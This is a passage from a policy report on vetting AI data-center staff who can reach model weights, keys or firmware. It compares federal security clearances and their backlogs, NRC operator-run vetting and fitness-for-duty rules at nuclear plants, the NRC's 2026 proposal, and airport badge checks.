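The simplest way around the rule is to take on classified work. This would cover the staff who do that work and perhaps some who work near it. Executive Order 12968 lets an agency approve people for entry to a facility, without a clearance, if they might be exposed to classified information by accident. The Defense Department could use that power to investigate the cooling engineers who service a classified hall. But neither measure would cover an administrator who handles only commercial weights.

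A clearance that depends on a contract can also end with it, because the government can terminate a facility clearance once the company no longer needs access. An operator whose license required cleared staff could then become unable to comply because an agency had chosen another supplier. Contracts may also end for political reasons. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) tells agencies to end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that repeatedly act against the administration's policies on military and intelligence AI. It would be unwise to make a safety requirement depend on a company's standing with its government customers.

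Building on federal land would not solve the problem either. In July 2025 the Energy Department chose four of its sites, including Oak Ridge and the Idaho National Laboratory, for private AI data centers. The department grants its own access authorizations, using the 13 SEAD 4 criteria it adopted in a 2017 Federal Register rule. But those authorizations cover classified matter and special nuclear material (plutonium and certain kinds of uranium), and a company that leases land at Oak Ridge to train a commercial model handles neither.

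The department's 2024 proposal would also extend its procedures to "sensitive positions", which need not involve classified information. SEAD 4 defines these positions by the harm that the person could do to national security, which would describe a custodian of model weights well. However, the position must be "within or in support of an agency". A contractor that runs a supercomputer for the department would probably qualify, but a tenant with only private customers probably would not.

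A program at the Department of Homeland Security comes closer, because it is meant for private companies. According to FindLaw's *DHS CCIPP*, the department may clear people at critical-infrastructure companies so that it can share classified information about cyber threats with them. The Code of Federal Regulations lists banks and power plants among the companies that can take part, and a large data center could plausibly join them. The department also takes on much of the work of a company's security officer. But each clearance depends on a need to receive classified information. The operator's head of security may need a briefing on a foreign hacking group, but a technician who replaces drives does not. An operator could try to invent such a need by briefing all twenty top-level staff, but the order's ban on excess clearances is meant to prevent this.

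Public-trust vetting is open to people who don't need classified access. The government uses it for jobs in which misconduct could do serious harm, such as running a benefits database. The investigation can be thorough, because the rules for contractors put high-risk positions in the same tier as Top Secret access. Here too, though, the person must be doing government work. ODNI's *Federal Personnel Vetting Management Standards* covers people who work "for or on behalf of" the federal government, and directs agencies to stop the investigation and the continuous vetting when that work ends.

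Public trust vetting could still help an operator that sells an unclassified AI service to an agency. The agency could designate the administrators who maintain the service as high-risk, and some of them probably manage the commercial machines as well. Public trust is probably the best existing route for a company that already has such a customer, although the agency decides which jobs to include and has little reason to pay for vetting the rest.

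### What NSPM-11 offers

President Trump signed NSPM-11 on June 5, 2026. It directs the Secretaries of War and Energy, the Director of National Intelligence and the head of the National Security Agency to develop partnerships with "willing private-sector companies" to protect the most advanced AI. The partnerships "may include" help with personnel vetting, along with intelligence on threats, joint tests of AI systems and better physical security for data centers. The law firm Crowell & Moring stresses in *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026) that participation is voluntary. The agencies must develop partnerships, but they need not include vetting in any of them.

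The 120-day deadline fell on October 3. As of early December, it is unclear whether any company has a partnership that includes vetting. The memorandum does not require the agencies to announce one, and both sides would have reasons to keep the details private.

Help under NSPM-11 would probably fall short of a clearance, because the memorandum directs agencies to act within existing law and does not change the rule that only people who need access to classified information can get one. An agency might advise a company on its screening, warn it that a foreign intelligence service is approaching its staff or, if privacy law allows, check consenting employees against intelligence files. That check would resemble the partial investigation that Gekker and colleagues proposed.

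The memorandum may also create more jobs that qualify for ordinary clearances. It calls for a plan to commission high-security AI computing facilities for the government, and contractors who run them would presumably need access to classified information. It also calls for a reserve of outside AI experts for agencies to draw on, though Crowell & Moring notes that it does not explain how the reserve would work.

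### A new statute

Congress could drop the requirement that data-center staff do classified work to get a clearance, but a licensing law would not do so by itself. Executive Order 12968 already covers agencies' licensees, and they still must need classified information to be cleared. To drop the requirement, a statute would have to mandate federal investigations for certain data-center jobs on the basis of the harm that people in those jobs could do. It would also have to name an agency to investigate and adjudicate, and specify who pays and what the operator may learn about the result.

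Nuclear law offers a precedent separate from the operator-run system at power plants. At the few private plants that handle large quantities of weapons-usable nuclear material, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission itself decides which workers may have access to it, after a federal background investigation, even if those workers see nothing classified. Workers need the stricter of two authorizations if their jobs would let them steal the material or commit dangerous sabotage, alone or with the help of people who lack that authorization. Others who need to enter the sensitive areas without an escort need the lesser one. Under a similar law, the twenty people at the example site who can reach weights, keys or firmware would need the stricter authorization, and the 130 others with unescorted access would need the lesser one.

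Congress would also have to decide how a rejected worker could appeal. In *Kaplan v. Conyers* (2013), a federal appeals court extended *Egan* to sensitive federal jobs that involve no classified information, so the government could argue for the same deference here. That argument might be weaker against a private technician, who would lose a job with a company rather than with the government. Congress could avoid much of that dispute by giving data-center workers the same right to a hearing that contractors' employees have when the Defense Department denies them a clearance.

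## How long clearances take and what that does to staffing

Even if Congress made data-center staff eligible for federal vetting, they would join the same queue as soldiers, civil servants and defense contractors. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) conducts about 95 percent of the government's background investigations. In September 2026 it reported that contractors' employees waited an average of 243 days, or about eight months, for a first Top Secret clearance and 197 days for a Secret one, according to ClearanceJobs, a recruiting and news site for people with clearances.

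| Stage | Secret | Top Secret |
|---|---|---|
| Initiation | 21 days | 20 days |
| Investigation | 59 days | 97 days |
| Adjudication | 117 days | 126 days |
| Total | 197 days | 243 days |

Adjudication takes longer than the investigation at both levels. Apart from DCSA's investigation, a Top Secret clearance takes almost five months on average.

### The backlog since 2018

The backlog of investigations peaked at about 725,000 cases in the spring of 2018. The government cut it to about 200,000 by early 2020, but it later grew again. It was 259,000 at the end of September 2024, according to the *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) from the Performance Accountability Council, the interagency body that oversees vetting reform. In an earlier report, the council described a backlog of 117,000 as a 56 percent fall since January 2025, which implies a total of about 266,000 that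 January.

DCSA then quickly cut the backlog to about 100,000 cases by January 2026. ClearanceJobs' *DCSA's Identity Crisis, Congressional Scrutiny, and GAO's Stark Warnings* (2026) cautioned in February that the improvement might not last. By the end of June the backlog had grown again, to 121,000, after the military and other agencies sent in more requests and continuous vetting produced more alerts that needed investigating.

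The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026) gives a much higher figure for the same quarter, more than 152,000. It mentions 27,000 investigations of alerts, up from 9,000 a quarter earlier. If the main report left those out, that would explain most of the difference, but that isn't stated in either document.

Contractors' Top Secret clearances sped up only slightly as the backlog shrank. They took between 239 and 249 days in the quarters up to early 2025, according to ClearanceJobs' *How Long Does It Take to Process a Security Clearance* (2025). In the last quarter of 2025, when the backlog had more than halved, they took 227 days, according to ClearanceJobs' *How Long Does It Take to Get a Clearance* (2026).

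Part of the reason is that the cases had moved from investigators to adjudicators. In March 2026, a DCSA adviser told NISPPAC, a government-industry committee on industrial security, that the push to finish investigations had sent adjudicators a large number of cases. They had a backlog of 3,000 Top Secret cases and 9,000 Secret cases, according to the committee's minutes (NISPPAC, 2026).

### Record speed and missed goals

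In early 2026 DCSA was completing the fastest 90 percent of Top Secret investigations in an average of 57 days and Secret ones in 44, according to the Performance Accountability Council. The government had last come close to those speeds in 2012. But *Personnel Vetting* (Czyz, 2026), testimony from Congress's watchdog, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), reports that agencies had missed their goals for nearly every stage of the process. The fastest 90 percent of Top Secret clearances had taken an average of 206 days, against a goal of 114.

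These statements are compatible because GAO's figures end in March 2025, a year before the record, and the 206 days cover the whole process, not just the investigation. The whole process has also become much faster since then. By early 2026 it took 148 days for the fastest 90 percent of high-risk cases, the group that includes Top Secret, but that was still about twice the government's new target of 75 days.

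The 57-day record probably describes only the last few weeks of its quarter, since the council's next report put the average for that quarter at 90 days. The same average still fell from 157 days in the summer of 2025 to 67 days in the spring of 2026.

All these averages leave out the slowest tenth of cases. Congress established that way of measuring in 2004, and the council has only now begun to report on every case. The two measures together show roughly how slow the omitted cases are. In the spring of 2026, the fastest 90 percent of high-risk investigations took 67 days on average, and all of them together took 82. For both to be true, the slowest tenth must have averaged about 217 days:

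(82 − 0.9 × 67) ÷ 0.1 = 217

That is more than three times as long as the rest, before adjudication begins. AI companies may have a disproportionate share of these cases because they hire many people with relatives abroad or careers in several countries, which take time to check.

GAO found that much of the older data was also wrong. GAO's *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025) checked 305 statistics from seven agencies for one quarter of 2024 and found 39 percent inaccurate and another 24 percent incomplete. Of the 42 statistics on timeliness, 36 were inaccurate, 14 of them by at least 20 percent.

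Most of the timeliness errors came from a mistake at DCSA. It should have removed the slowest tenth of cases by total time and averaged each stage over the rest, but it also removed the slowest tenth for each stage. A case with a slow start and a quick finish would drop out of the average for the first stage, which made that stage look faster than it was. At one agency, the reported time for initiation was 28 days when it should have been 36. The mistake also made the Defense Department appear to meet a goal for contractors that it had missed.

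DCSA made this mistake from 2020 through 2024 and corrected it for fiscal year 2025. The mistake made the earlier years look better than they were, so it does not undermine the 2026 record. GAO also noted that the measured time began only when applicants submitted their forms, which left out up to 15 days they spent filling in the forms and correcting errors.

### New software and AI

The government's plans for faster vetting depend heavily on the National Background Investigation Services (NBIS), a computer system that is years late. In 2015, breaches at the Office of Personnel Management exposed vetting files on more than 22 million people. The Defense Department began building NBIS as a replacement system the next year and expected to finish in 2019.

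By the end of fiscal year 2024, the department had spent $2.4 billion on NBIS and the old systems combined, and it expects to spend another $2.2 billion through 2031. It paused the project in early 2024 and decided to modernize the old systems instead of building everything from scratch. It now aims to finish development by the end of September 2027, which is also DCSA's deadline for retiring an older system called PIPS.

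Czyz reported that GAO now trusts the cost estimate but not the schedule. The managers had not worked out which delays would hold up the whole project or analyzed the risks to the completion date. At least 46 percent of the milestones that depend on NBIS had slipped between April 2025 and January 2026. Anyone designing a license condition should probably assume that the new system will not be ready when the first applications arrive. They should also consider the 2015 breaches, because a file on the debts and foreign relatives of every weight custodian would be very useful to a foreign intelligence service.

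A service called eVetting already approves simple cases by applying fixed rules, without a human adjudicator. It made more than 102,000 favorable decisions in 2025 and saved an estimated 4.2 million days, or about 41 days per case. Its rules for final decisions cover Secret-level and moderate-risk public-trust cases, so it could help technicians who need Secret clearances but not custodians who need Top Secret ones.

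DCSA is also trying AI. In *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says*, DiMolfetta (2026) quoted an official who described using AI to make "little tiny decisions" and then pass them to a human. "Months to hours" can only describe particular steps, since the average Top Secret case still took eight months according to DCSA's own figures three months later. AI might shorten that time considerably if DCSA uses it for adjudication, where contractors' cases now spend the most time.

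### Staffing the example site

If Congress requires Top Secret clearances for the twenty people at the example site who can reach weights, keys or firmware, the operator should expect two of them to be among the slowest tenth of cases. If the cases are independent, the chance of at least two such delays is 61 percent, and the chance of none is 0.9 to the 20th power, or about 12 percent. The cases may not be fully independent, because a problem at the sponsoring agency could delay all twenty together.

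The operator cannot choose which two of the twenty people will be missing. In the leanest arrangement for the site, only three administrators ran the system that approves access for everyone else, and there is a 27 percent chance that at least one of them would be among the slow cases.

If nobody could start before getting a clearance, the twenty would wait a combined 4,860 days, or more than 13 years. If three of them then left each year and each replacement waited 243 days, an average of about two jobs would be vacant at any time.

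The operator could shorten the wait in several ways:

| Approach | Assumptions | Combined wait |
|---|---|---|
| Wait for full clearances | All 20 wait 243 days | 4,860 days |
| Hire some people already cleared | 10 transfer in 2 days; 10 wait 243 days | 2,450 days |
| Use interim access | 16 start after 24 days; 4 wait 243 days | 1,356 days |
| File 180 days before the jobs start | All 20 wait about 63 more days on average | At least 1,260 days |

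Interim access would help a lot. About 80 percent of workers in federal vetting start on a preliminary decision, according to partial data from the council, and in the spring of 2026 those decisions took an average of 24 days for high-risk jobs. The table applies the same figures to a data center, which may be optimistic. The four people left waiting would tend to be the complicated cases, so they could easily wait longer than 243 days.

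A preliminary decision rests only on the applicant's form, fingerprints and a few quick record checks, which may well miss a link to a foreign intelligence service. A custodian with interim access could copy the weights on the first day. The operator should therefore pair each employee who has interim access with someone who has a full clearance, but a new site might not have anyone who does.

Filing early avoids that risk, because a candidate with a written offer can stay in their old job until the clearance comes through. But strong candidates may not want to wait eight months to start. The operator also cannot easily file for spare people, because the rule against building up a cache of cleared employees is meant to prevent that. It would need to file for 24 people to have a 91 percent chance that at least 20 of their cases fall outside the slowest tenth.

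Early filing may be easier for the classified hall from the previous section, because accrediting the hall could take longer than clearing its staff. An industry representative told NISPPAC that accreditation of secure facilities was taking 12 to 18 months. An operator that applied for staff clearances at the start of that process would probably have most of its staff cleared before the hall could open.

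Hiring people who already have clearances is the fastest option when it works. DCSA takes up to two days to approve a transfer within the Defense Department. But the U.S. Intelligence Community's *Security Clearance Process* tells applicants that an existing clearance may not speed up the community's own vetting, which takes nine to twelve months on average. An unresolved alert from continuous vetting can also block a transfer. Few people with clearances know how to manage firmware on an AI cluster, so operators would soon be hiring them from one another.

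Refusals would probably cause less trouble than delays. The head of the Defense Department's hearings office told NISPPAC that 98 percent of applications and reinvestigations end favorably. At that rate, there is a one-in-three chance that the government refuses at least one of the twenty. The approval rate could be lower for AI staff, who may have more foreign ties than the average defense worker.

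### What an industry-wide mandate would add

The effect on the national queue depends mostly on how many of each site's staff the mandate covers. DCSA conducted 142,800 Top Secret-level and 426,400 Secret-level investigations in fiscal year 2025, according to testimony by its acting director (Overbaugh 2026, *Overbaugh Written Statement*). That is about 391 and 1,168 a day. The estimates below assume that the license covers 50 sites like the example site, that everyone applies at once, and that DCSA keeps the same pace.

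| Who needs vetting | New cases | Extra work for DCSA |
|---|---|---|
| The 20 people with access to weights, keys or firmware, at Top Secret level | 1,000 | About 3 days |
| The 130 others with unescorted access, at Secret level | 6,500 | About 6 days |
| All 150, at Top Secret level | 7,500 | About 19 days |
| 600 refit workers, at Secret level | 30,000 | About 26 days |

Investigators could absorb the first group without much difficulty. Adjudicators might struggle more, because 1,000 cases would equal a third of their Top Secret backlog in March, and the 6,500 hall workers would equal more than two-thirds of their Secret backlog. Congress could avoid most of the surge by phasing in the requirement over a year or two. After that, if 15 percent of staff leave each year, the 50 sites would need only about 150 Top Secret investigations and 975 Secret ones annually.

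With 200 sites instead of 50, vetting all 150 people per site at Top Secret level would take DCSA about 77 days, enough to delay clearances across the government. Refit workers at those sites would add 120,000 cases, roughly doubling the backlog DCSA had in June. Most of the effort spent vetting them would be wasted, because a Secret clearance takes more than six months and many of them would finish their work before it arrived.

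## Operator-run vetting at nuclear power plants

Most workers at commercial nuclear power plants do not have to wait for a federal clearance, because the plant's operator vets them under NRC rules. The United States has more than 90 commercial reactors, so this system covers a large workforce.

The main rule is section 73.56 of the NRC's regulations, *Personnel access authorization requirements for nuclear power plants* (eCFR). The NRC tightened control of access after September 11, 2001, first through advisories and orders, according to its *Access Authorization*. The current rule dates from 2009. It covers everyone who may enter a plant's protected area (the guarded zone around the reactor) without an escort, as well as guards, alarm-station staff and the officials who decide on access.

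The part of the rule most useful for data centers covers anyone who could harm the plant's safety or security electronically, "either on site or remotely". A similar rule for data centers would require vetting for a firmware administrator who worked from home and never visited a machine hall.

### From application to decision

Suppose a network administrator applies for a job at a nuclear plant. Like the clearance applicant described earlier, the administrator has a nine-year-old drug conviction and a brother in a foreign ministry.

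The plant cannot start vetting an administrator until they sign a consent form, which also allows the plant to share its findings with other plants. The administrator may withdraw consent at any time, but this ends the application, and other plants can see the withdrawal. Refusing consent, lying about personal history or hiding an earlier denial is enough reason for the plant to deny access.

The plant then confirms that the Social Security number belongs to the administrator. If the administrator is a foreign national, the plant also verifies their immigration status. The NRC issued a separate notice on foreign workers in 2026.

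The employment check goes back three years. The plant contacts every employer from the most recent year. For the two years before that, it contacts the employer the administrator worked for longest in each calendar month. It asks why the administrator left and whether the employer would hire them again, and it looks into any periods of unemployment. If an employer does not answer within three business days, the plant records that and finds another source.

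Next the plant reviews the administrator's full credit history, partly to look for signs of a stolen identity. If an applicant has less than seven years of US credit history because they lived abroad, the plant must try to get information from the other country and document its attempts. It also calls references, who cannot be close relatives or members of the administrator's household.

Section 73.57 governs the criminal-record check. According to FindLaw, the plant sends fingerprints to the NRC, which forwards them to the Justice Department and returns whatever the FBI finds. Employees who hold an active security clearance can skip this step. The plant may not refuse someone solely because of an arrest that ended in acquittal or dismissal, or an arrest more than a year old with no known outcome. Before refusing an applicant, the plant must show them the FBI record and allow at least ten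 days to begin a challenge. If the applicant challenges the record, the plant must wait for the FBI to confirm or correct it.

The administrator also takes a standardized psychological test. A licensed psychologist or psychiatrist sets the score thresholds in advance and interviews anyone whose results suggest a problem. Network administrators are interviewed whatever their scores, because the rule classifies their job as critical to the plant. Employment law limits psychological tests of this kind at ordinary companies. The remaining steps are a drug and alcohol test and an exam on how to recognize and report worrying behavior in coworkers.

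A reviewing official at the plant then weighs all the findings. The official may refuse an applicant as soon as a disqualifying fact turns up, but can approve one only after all the results are in. The rule does not list disqualifying crimes, so the official could decide that a nine-year-old drug conviction no longer matters. The brother might never come up, because plants may ask about foreign relatives, contacts or travel but are not required to. A clearance adjudicator would want to know a great deal about the brother.

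The rule sets no deadline for the decision and does not require plants to publish how long vetting takes or how many people go through it. However, plants can use the information they collect for only 30 days. A plant that takes longer to decide must repeat the parts that have expired. This suggests that vetting normally takes weeks, compared with eight months for a first Top Secret clearance.

If the official denies the administrator access, the plant has to explain why, accept new information and arrange an impartial review by managers who were not involved in the decision. The administrator has no access during the review but can request the file, from which the plant may remove its sources' names. The rule provides no appeal to the NRC. Union members may also be able to take a denial to arbitration under their contract, because a federal appeals court held in *Exelon v. Local 15* (2012)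 that NRC rules do not prevent this. By contrast, someone who loses a government clearance can rarely get any outsider to reconsider the merits.

### Keeping access

Approval lasts only while the administrator remains in the program. The plant repeats the criminal and credit checks every three years for workers in critical jobs, such as network administrators, armed guards and reactor operators, and every five years for everyone else. Workers in critical jobs also repeat the psychological assessment every five years. All workers must promptly report their own arrests, and the reviewing official must reconsider their access on the day the report arrives.

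On this schedule, the example site would recheck about 33 people a year, with its 20 most sensitive staff on the three-year cycle and the other 130 on the five-year cycle. Under the SL5 draft, a top group of 150 would need about 138 rescreenings a year. The nuclear schedule is much cheaper, but a custodian of model weights could be in serious debt for almost three years before a credit check revealed it.

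At least every 31 days, a manager must also reapprove the list of people with access to a plant's vital areas, which contain the equipment most important to safety. The list may include only people who still need to enter those areas. This review is one of the easiest parts for data centers to copy because it costs little, and it removes permissions that people no longer need.

### What the NRC inspects

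The NRC approves each plant's security plan, which includes its vetting program, and NRC inspectors can examine the criminal-history records and shared databases that plants use. The NRC leaves most of the routine checking to the plants. A plant must audit its own program about every 24 months and audit any vetting services from off-site contractors about every 12 months. The auditors must be independent of the people whose work they review. The plant must also vet the staff who collect and evaluate the information, since a corrupt reviewing official could let in anyone.

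The NRC does not redo individual decisions or tell plants how to weigh a bankruptcy against good references. An inspector can easily spot a missing credit report, but would find it much harder to show that an official misjudged someone. The system is therefore probably better at producing complete files than good decisions.

The NRC also recently approved changes to its inspection program that cut resources for security inspections by about half, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis. A new AI regulator would probably start with few inspectors too, so it would depend heavily on operators to audit themselves honestly.

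### Sharing results between plants

Nuclear plants depend on contractors who move from plant to plant. Each reactor shuts down every 18 to 24 months to refuel, and the plant brings in hundreds of contractors for a few weeks. If every plant had to vet each of them from scratch, some would barely be cleared before the work ended.

The industry's solution is a shared database called the Personnel Access Data System, which the Nuclear Energy Institute, a trade association, has run for its members. Plants use it to see whether a worker has current access elsewhere, has had it recently or has lost it. Under the rule, a plant may rely on another plant's checks but must make sure the other program met the NRC's requirements. Plants can accept one another's work because they all follow the same rule under the same regulator. Each plant still decides for itself whether to grant access and is responsible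 for that decision.

How much a plant must repeat depends on how long the worker has been without access:

| Time since last access | What the plant must do |
|---|---|
| Up to 30 days | Get consent and a personal history; verify identity |
| 31 to 365 days | Update the other checks, but without a new psychological assessment; the employment check may finish shortly after access resumes |
| More than a year but less than three | Check employment since the last access; repeat the psychological assessment |
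| Three years or more, or no earlier access | Complete the full process |

This assumes that the worker left on good terms. A worker turned away by one plant may not enter any other plant, even with an escort, until they complete the full process again. If a plant learns something damaging about a worker who has access elsewhere, it must tell the other plant's reviewing official the same day.

AI data centers could save a lot of work by sharing vetting in this way. Suppose 50 sites each bring in 600 temporary workers for a refit, and the average worker works on three of these refits in a year. If each site did its own vetting, the sites would need 30,000 full investigations. With a shared system, they would need 10,000, plus 20,000 updates, many of them short.

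The disadvantage is that one plant's mistake can shut a worker out of the whole industry. The rule reduces this danger a little. If a plant suspends someone's access only because paperwork is late, it must not report the suspension as a denial, and once the paperwork is complete it must normally erase any record linking the worker to the suspension. AI operators would also have to protect the database from foreign intelligence services.

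### Fitness for duty

Part 26 of the NRC's regulations sets fitness-for-work rules for everyone with unescorted access to a plant's protected area, and for some others. They take drug and alcohol tests before they get access, at random afterward, when a supervisor suspects impairment, after certain accidents, and as follow-up to an earlier violation. The drugs include marijuana, cocaine, amphetamines and opioids. A blood-alcohol level of 0.04 percent counts as a violation, and the limit is lower for people who have been at work for an hour or more.

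Plants must currently conduct at least half as many random tests each year as there are people in the program. If a plant tests at that minimum rate and draws names every week, each person has about a 39 percent chance of being tested at least once in a year. The chance is below 50 percent because a worker who has just been tested can be chosen again.

After a first positive test, a worker normally loses access for at least 14 days and can return only after an expert finds them fit. A second positive test leads to a loss of access for at least five years, and any further violation leads to a permanent ban. Anyone who tries to cheat on a test is permanently banned on the first attempt.

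The industry's overall rate of positive tests has historically been around 1 percent or lower. In a June proposal to revise its security rules, the NRC (2026) reports that contractors and vendors test positive two to three times as often as the plants' own employees. It also reports that 25 to 30 percent of drug-testing violations each year are attempts to cheat, often with synthetic urine. This counts only the attempts that plants detected, so drug use is probably somewhat more common than the results suggest.

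Plants also check the laboratories by sending them disguised samples with known contents. Every year these checks reveal poor performance, including drugs that a laboratory failed to detect. Data-center regulators could test background screeners in a similar way, by submitting a few invented applicants with planted problems and counting how many of the problems the screeners find.

Part 26 also limits working hours for staff such as reactor operators, security officers and those who maintain important equipment. They may normally work no more than 16 hours in any 24, 26 hours in any 48 and 72 hours in any seven days. They must have at least ten hours off between shifts, or eight when a crew changes schedules, and a 34-hour break in every nine days. A plant can limit average hours to 54 a week over a period of up to six weeks instead of giving a set number of days off.

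### What data centers could adopt

These rules address a hazard that AI data centers mostly lack. A drunk or exhausted reactor operator can contribute to an accident that releases radiation. An impaired technician in a machine hall might ruin a training run or get a dangerous electric shock, but workplace safety rules already cover the shock, and the data-center operator has its own reasons to protect the run. Stealing model weights is deliberate, and checks for impairment would miss the many potential thieves who are sober. Drug use can leave someone short of money or easier to blackmail, but random urine tests are a crude way to identify those risks.

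Some fitness rules are easier to justify for armed guards, who can hurt people, and for the second person in a dual-authorization system. A custodian who has been awake for 20 hours may approve a malicious firmware change without really reading it. Limits on working hours would also affect staffing. If custodians averaged 54 hours a week, the operator would need at least seven to keep two in one hall around the clock.

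| Nuclear requirement | Value for an AI data center |
|---|---|
| Vetting people who can act remotely | High; it covers firmware and network administrators |
| FBI record check | High, but Congress would have to authorize it |
| Employment and credit checks | High, though three years of employment history is too little for weight custodians |
| Shared vetting records | High, especially for refit crews and vendor engineers |
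| Monthly review of access lists | High, and cheap |
| Psychological assessment | Uncertain; it looks for disturbance, which a calm and well-trained spy may not show |
| Random drug and alcohol tests | Low for most jobs; reasonable for armed guards |
| Limits on working hours | Moderate for guards and people who approve sensitive commands |

The larger problem is that the nuclear system is designed for a different kind of adversary. Plants must be able to resist a "design basis threat", the NRC's description of the attackers they should expect, which the NRC says focuses on non-state actors. Checks of criminal records, references and personality seem reasonably suited to finding a violent extremist or an unstable employee, but they are much less likely to expose a candidate whom a foreign intelligence service has prepared well. Sabotage at a reactor is also hard to miss, whereas the theft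 of model weights can go unnoticed because copying a file leaves the original in place. An AI licensing law that simply copied section 73.56 would give operators a good basic system for vetting hall technicians, but it would do little to stop infiltration by foreign intelligence services, which worries specialists most.

### The June 2026 proposal

The nuclear rules may soon change. In May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which told the NRC to revise its regulations and reduce unnecessary burdens. The NRC published its proposal for security and fitness for duty on June 26, 2026, and took comments until July 27. These are the main changes to vetting:

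| Subject | Current rule | Proposal | NRC's reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random drug and alcohol tests | 50 percent a year | 25 percent for most plant employees | They test positive less often than contractors and rarely cheat |
| Credit history | Checked at the start and every three or five years | Checked only at the start | Repeat checks add little to criminal-record updates and behavioral observation |
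| Identity | Rule specifies certain checks | Methods move to guidance | Plants get flexibility and still report names to the FBI's Threat Screening Center |
| Supervisor review | Every year for everyone | Every year only if the supervisor seldom sees the person | Regular contact makes a formal review redundant |
| Audits | Every 24 months; 12 for contractors' services | Every 36 months; 24 for contractors' services | Lower cost, with NRC inspections continuing |
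| Full vetting at a new plant | Begins before fuel arrives | Begins before fuel goes into the reactor | Risk starts to rise only when loading begins |

The law firm Pillsbury notes that contractors, vendors, and employees in critical safety and security jobs would stay at the 50 percent testing rate. For everyone else, the chance of at least one random test in a year would fall from about 39 percent to 22 percent, and the chance of going three years without one would rise from 22 percent to 47 percent. The NRC bases this change on about 35 years of test results, which is better evidence than it offers for most of its other changes. The NRC would also let plants use saliva tests in all cases. Cheating would be harder because a collector can watch the person give the sample, which may offset some of the lost deterrence.

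Plants that sign up for a federal monitoring service such as Rap Back could do some checks less often.

The NRC has a weaker case for dropping repeat credit checks. The agency cites operating experience but does not say how many problems those checks have found. Even if they found few at nuclear plants, they may matter more at data centers, because a file of model weights could be worth a great deal to a buyer and new debts could plausibly lead an employee to sell one. An AI regulator should probably keep the checks for the twenty or so people at each site who could copy weights or keys.

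Several of the changes also weaken the safeguards the NRC relies on to justify the others. The agency argues that behavioral observation will catch what credit checks miss, but it would require fewer supervisor reviews. It would also require refresher training on fitness for duty, which includes how to spot impairment, every two years instead of every year. It says its own inspections will make up for less frequent audits, but it had just halved the resources for security inspections. Each change may be reasonable alone, but together they leave fewer chances to notice that a worker has changed since being hired.

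The later start for vetting would be a poor model for AI. The NRC reasons that fresh fuel is no more dangerous on site than it was in transit, and it had already allowed this delay at the Vogtle plant in Georgia in 2021. A data center that followed this approach would begin full vetting when the first model weights arrive. That would be too late to vet the builders, who could have tampered with the halls months earlier.

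A less prominent part of the proposal, pooled testing, would suit data centers better. Employees at a plant with a small staff can start to predict random tests, so the NRC would require small plants to combine their staff with those of other companies in one testing pool. A group of twenty custodians at a data center would also be small enough to predict the tests. If AI regulators wanted random tests or random file reviews for such a group, they could pool several sites.

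### Reasons, objections and status

In the NRC (2026) announcement, Chairman Ho Nieh said that the existing rules reflected "the threats and technologies of the past" and that the changes would remove burdens without compromising security. The NRC estimates that the whole package would save between $561 million and $1.01 billion over 30 years, depending on the discount rate. That estimate also covers guards, barriers and spent-fuel storage, so it is of little use for estimating how much plants would save on vetting.

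The Union of Concerned Scientists (UCS), which has long campaigned for stricter nuclear security, objects to the package. In *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026), UCS's director of nuclear power safety, Edwin Lyman, argued that the aim was "simply to save reactor owners money" by letting them spend less on security staff and programs. His most detailed criticisms concern armed response. The proposal would let plants, with the NRC's approval, rely on local police instead of their own armed guards, and Lyman thinks the police would be too slow and too poorly trained. The statement does not discuss credit checks or random testing, so it is little help in judging those changes.

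A related NRC proposal on radioactive materials would end the requirement to reinvestigate workers every ten years. *Right-Sizing Nuclear Materials Security*, a comment on that proposal by the Breakthrough Institute, which generally favors nuclear power, recommends pairing the change with periodic random sampling. The same idea could work for credit checks. A plant that rechecked a random tenth of its staff each year would save most of the cost and find out whether the checks still uncovered anything.

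As of early December 2026, the NRC had not issued a final security rule, so the current requirements still apply. The executive order gave the agency 18 months to finish its revisions, according to the NRC's *Wholesale Revision of Regulations Under Executive Order 14300*, and that period ended on November 23. A schedule from the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026), an advocacy group for advanced reactors, had already put the final security rule at January 11, 2027. The NRC has been slow with other rules too, and finalized its first major change to reactor regulations under the order, a rule on reactor designs, only in October (gHale, 2026, *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK’d*).

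### Lighter rules for new reactors

The NRC has already finished one set of lighter vetting rules. In March 2026 it published Part 53, a licensing system for new types of reactors. Operators can use a simpler vetting program if they show that an attack on the plant could not cause a large release of radiation. Other Part 53 plants must follow section 73.56.

The simpler program, in eCFR's *Access authorization program for commercial nuclear plants*, still requires consent, a background investigation, a credit check and FBI fingerprints. Workers must report their own arrests and any worrying behavior they see in others. But it has no psychological assessment, and the plant repeats the FBI check only every ten years. Supervisors may observe workers by video, which suits a small plant with few people on site. Full vetting starts just before the operator loads fuel. The June proposal would allow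 the same timing at other new plants. It would also let conventional licensees use the simpler program if they could show that no attack within the design basis threat would cause a large release, even without guards or emergency action.

The NRC is considering giving still more freedom to operators of microreactors, which are small enough to run at remote sites with few staff. According to Pillsbury, a separate proposal, Part 57, would let some of these operators design their own fitness-for-duty programs if no credible worker mistake could expose people to more than a set dose of radiation.

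An AI regulator could use the same principle to vary the requirements by site. A data center that held only encrypted weights, with the keys stored elsewhere, could qualify for lighter vetting because a dishonest technician there couldn't steal anything readable. The operator would have to prove this to the regulator first, and the exemption should end as soon as anyone loaded a decrypted model onto the machines. One software change could remove a data center's protection, whereas reactor designers can rely on physics to limit the harm from an attack.

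## Airport badges and other checks shared by operator and government

US airports and the federal government share the vetting of airport workers. The airport operator, usually a city or a public authority, identifies applicants, judges their criminal records and issues the badges. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) checks terrorism watchlists and immigration status, and can order the airport to refuse or revoke a badge. In 2015, more than 900,000 workers had active badges for the secure areas of more than 400 airports, so the system is a useful model for vetting large numbers of people in ordinary jobs.

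Until late 2001, airports relied mainly on applicants' employment histories. The Federal Aviation Administration decided this was inadequate, so its rule *Criminal History Records Checks* (2001) added fingerprint checks for everyone.

### From application to badge

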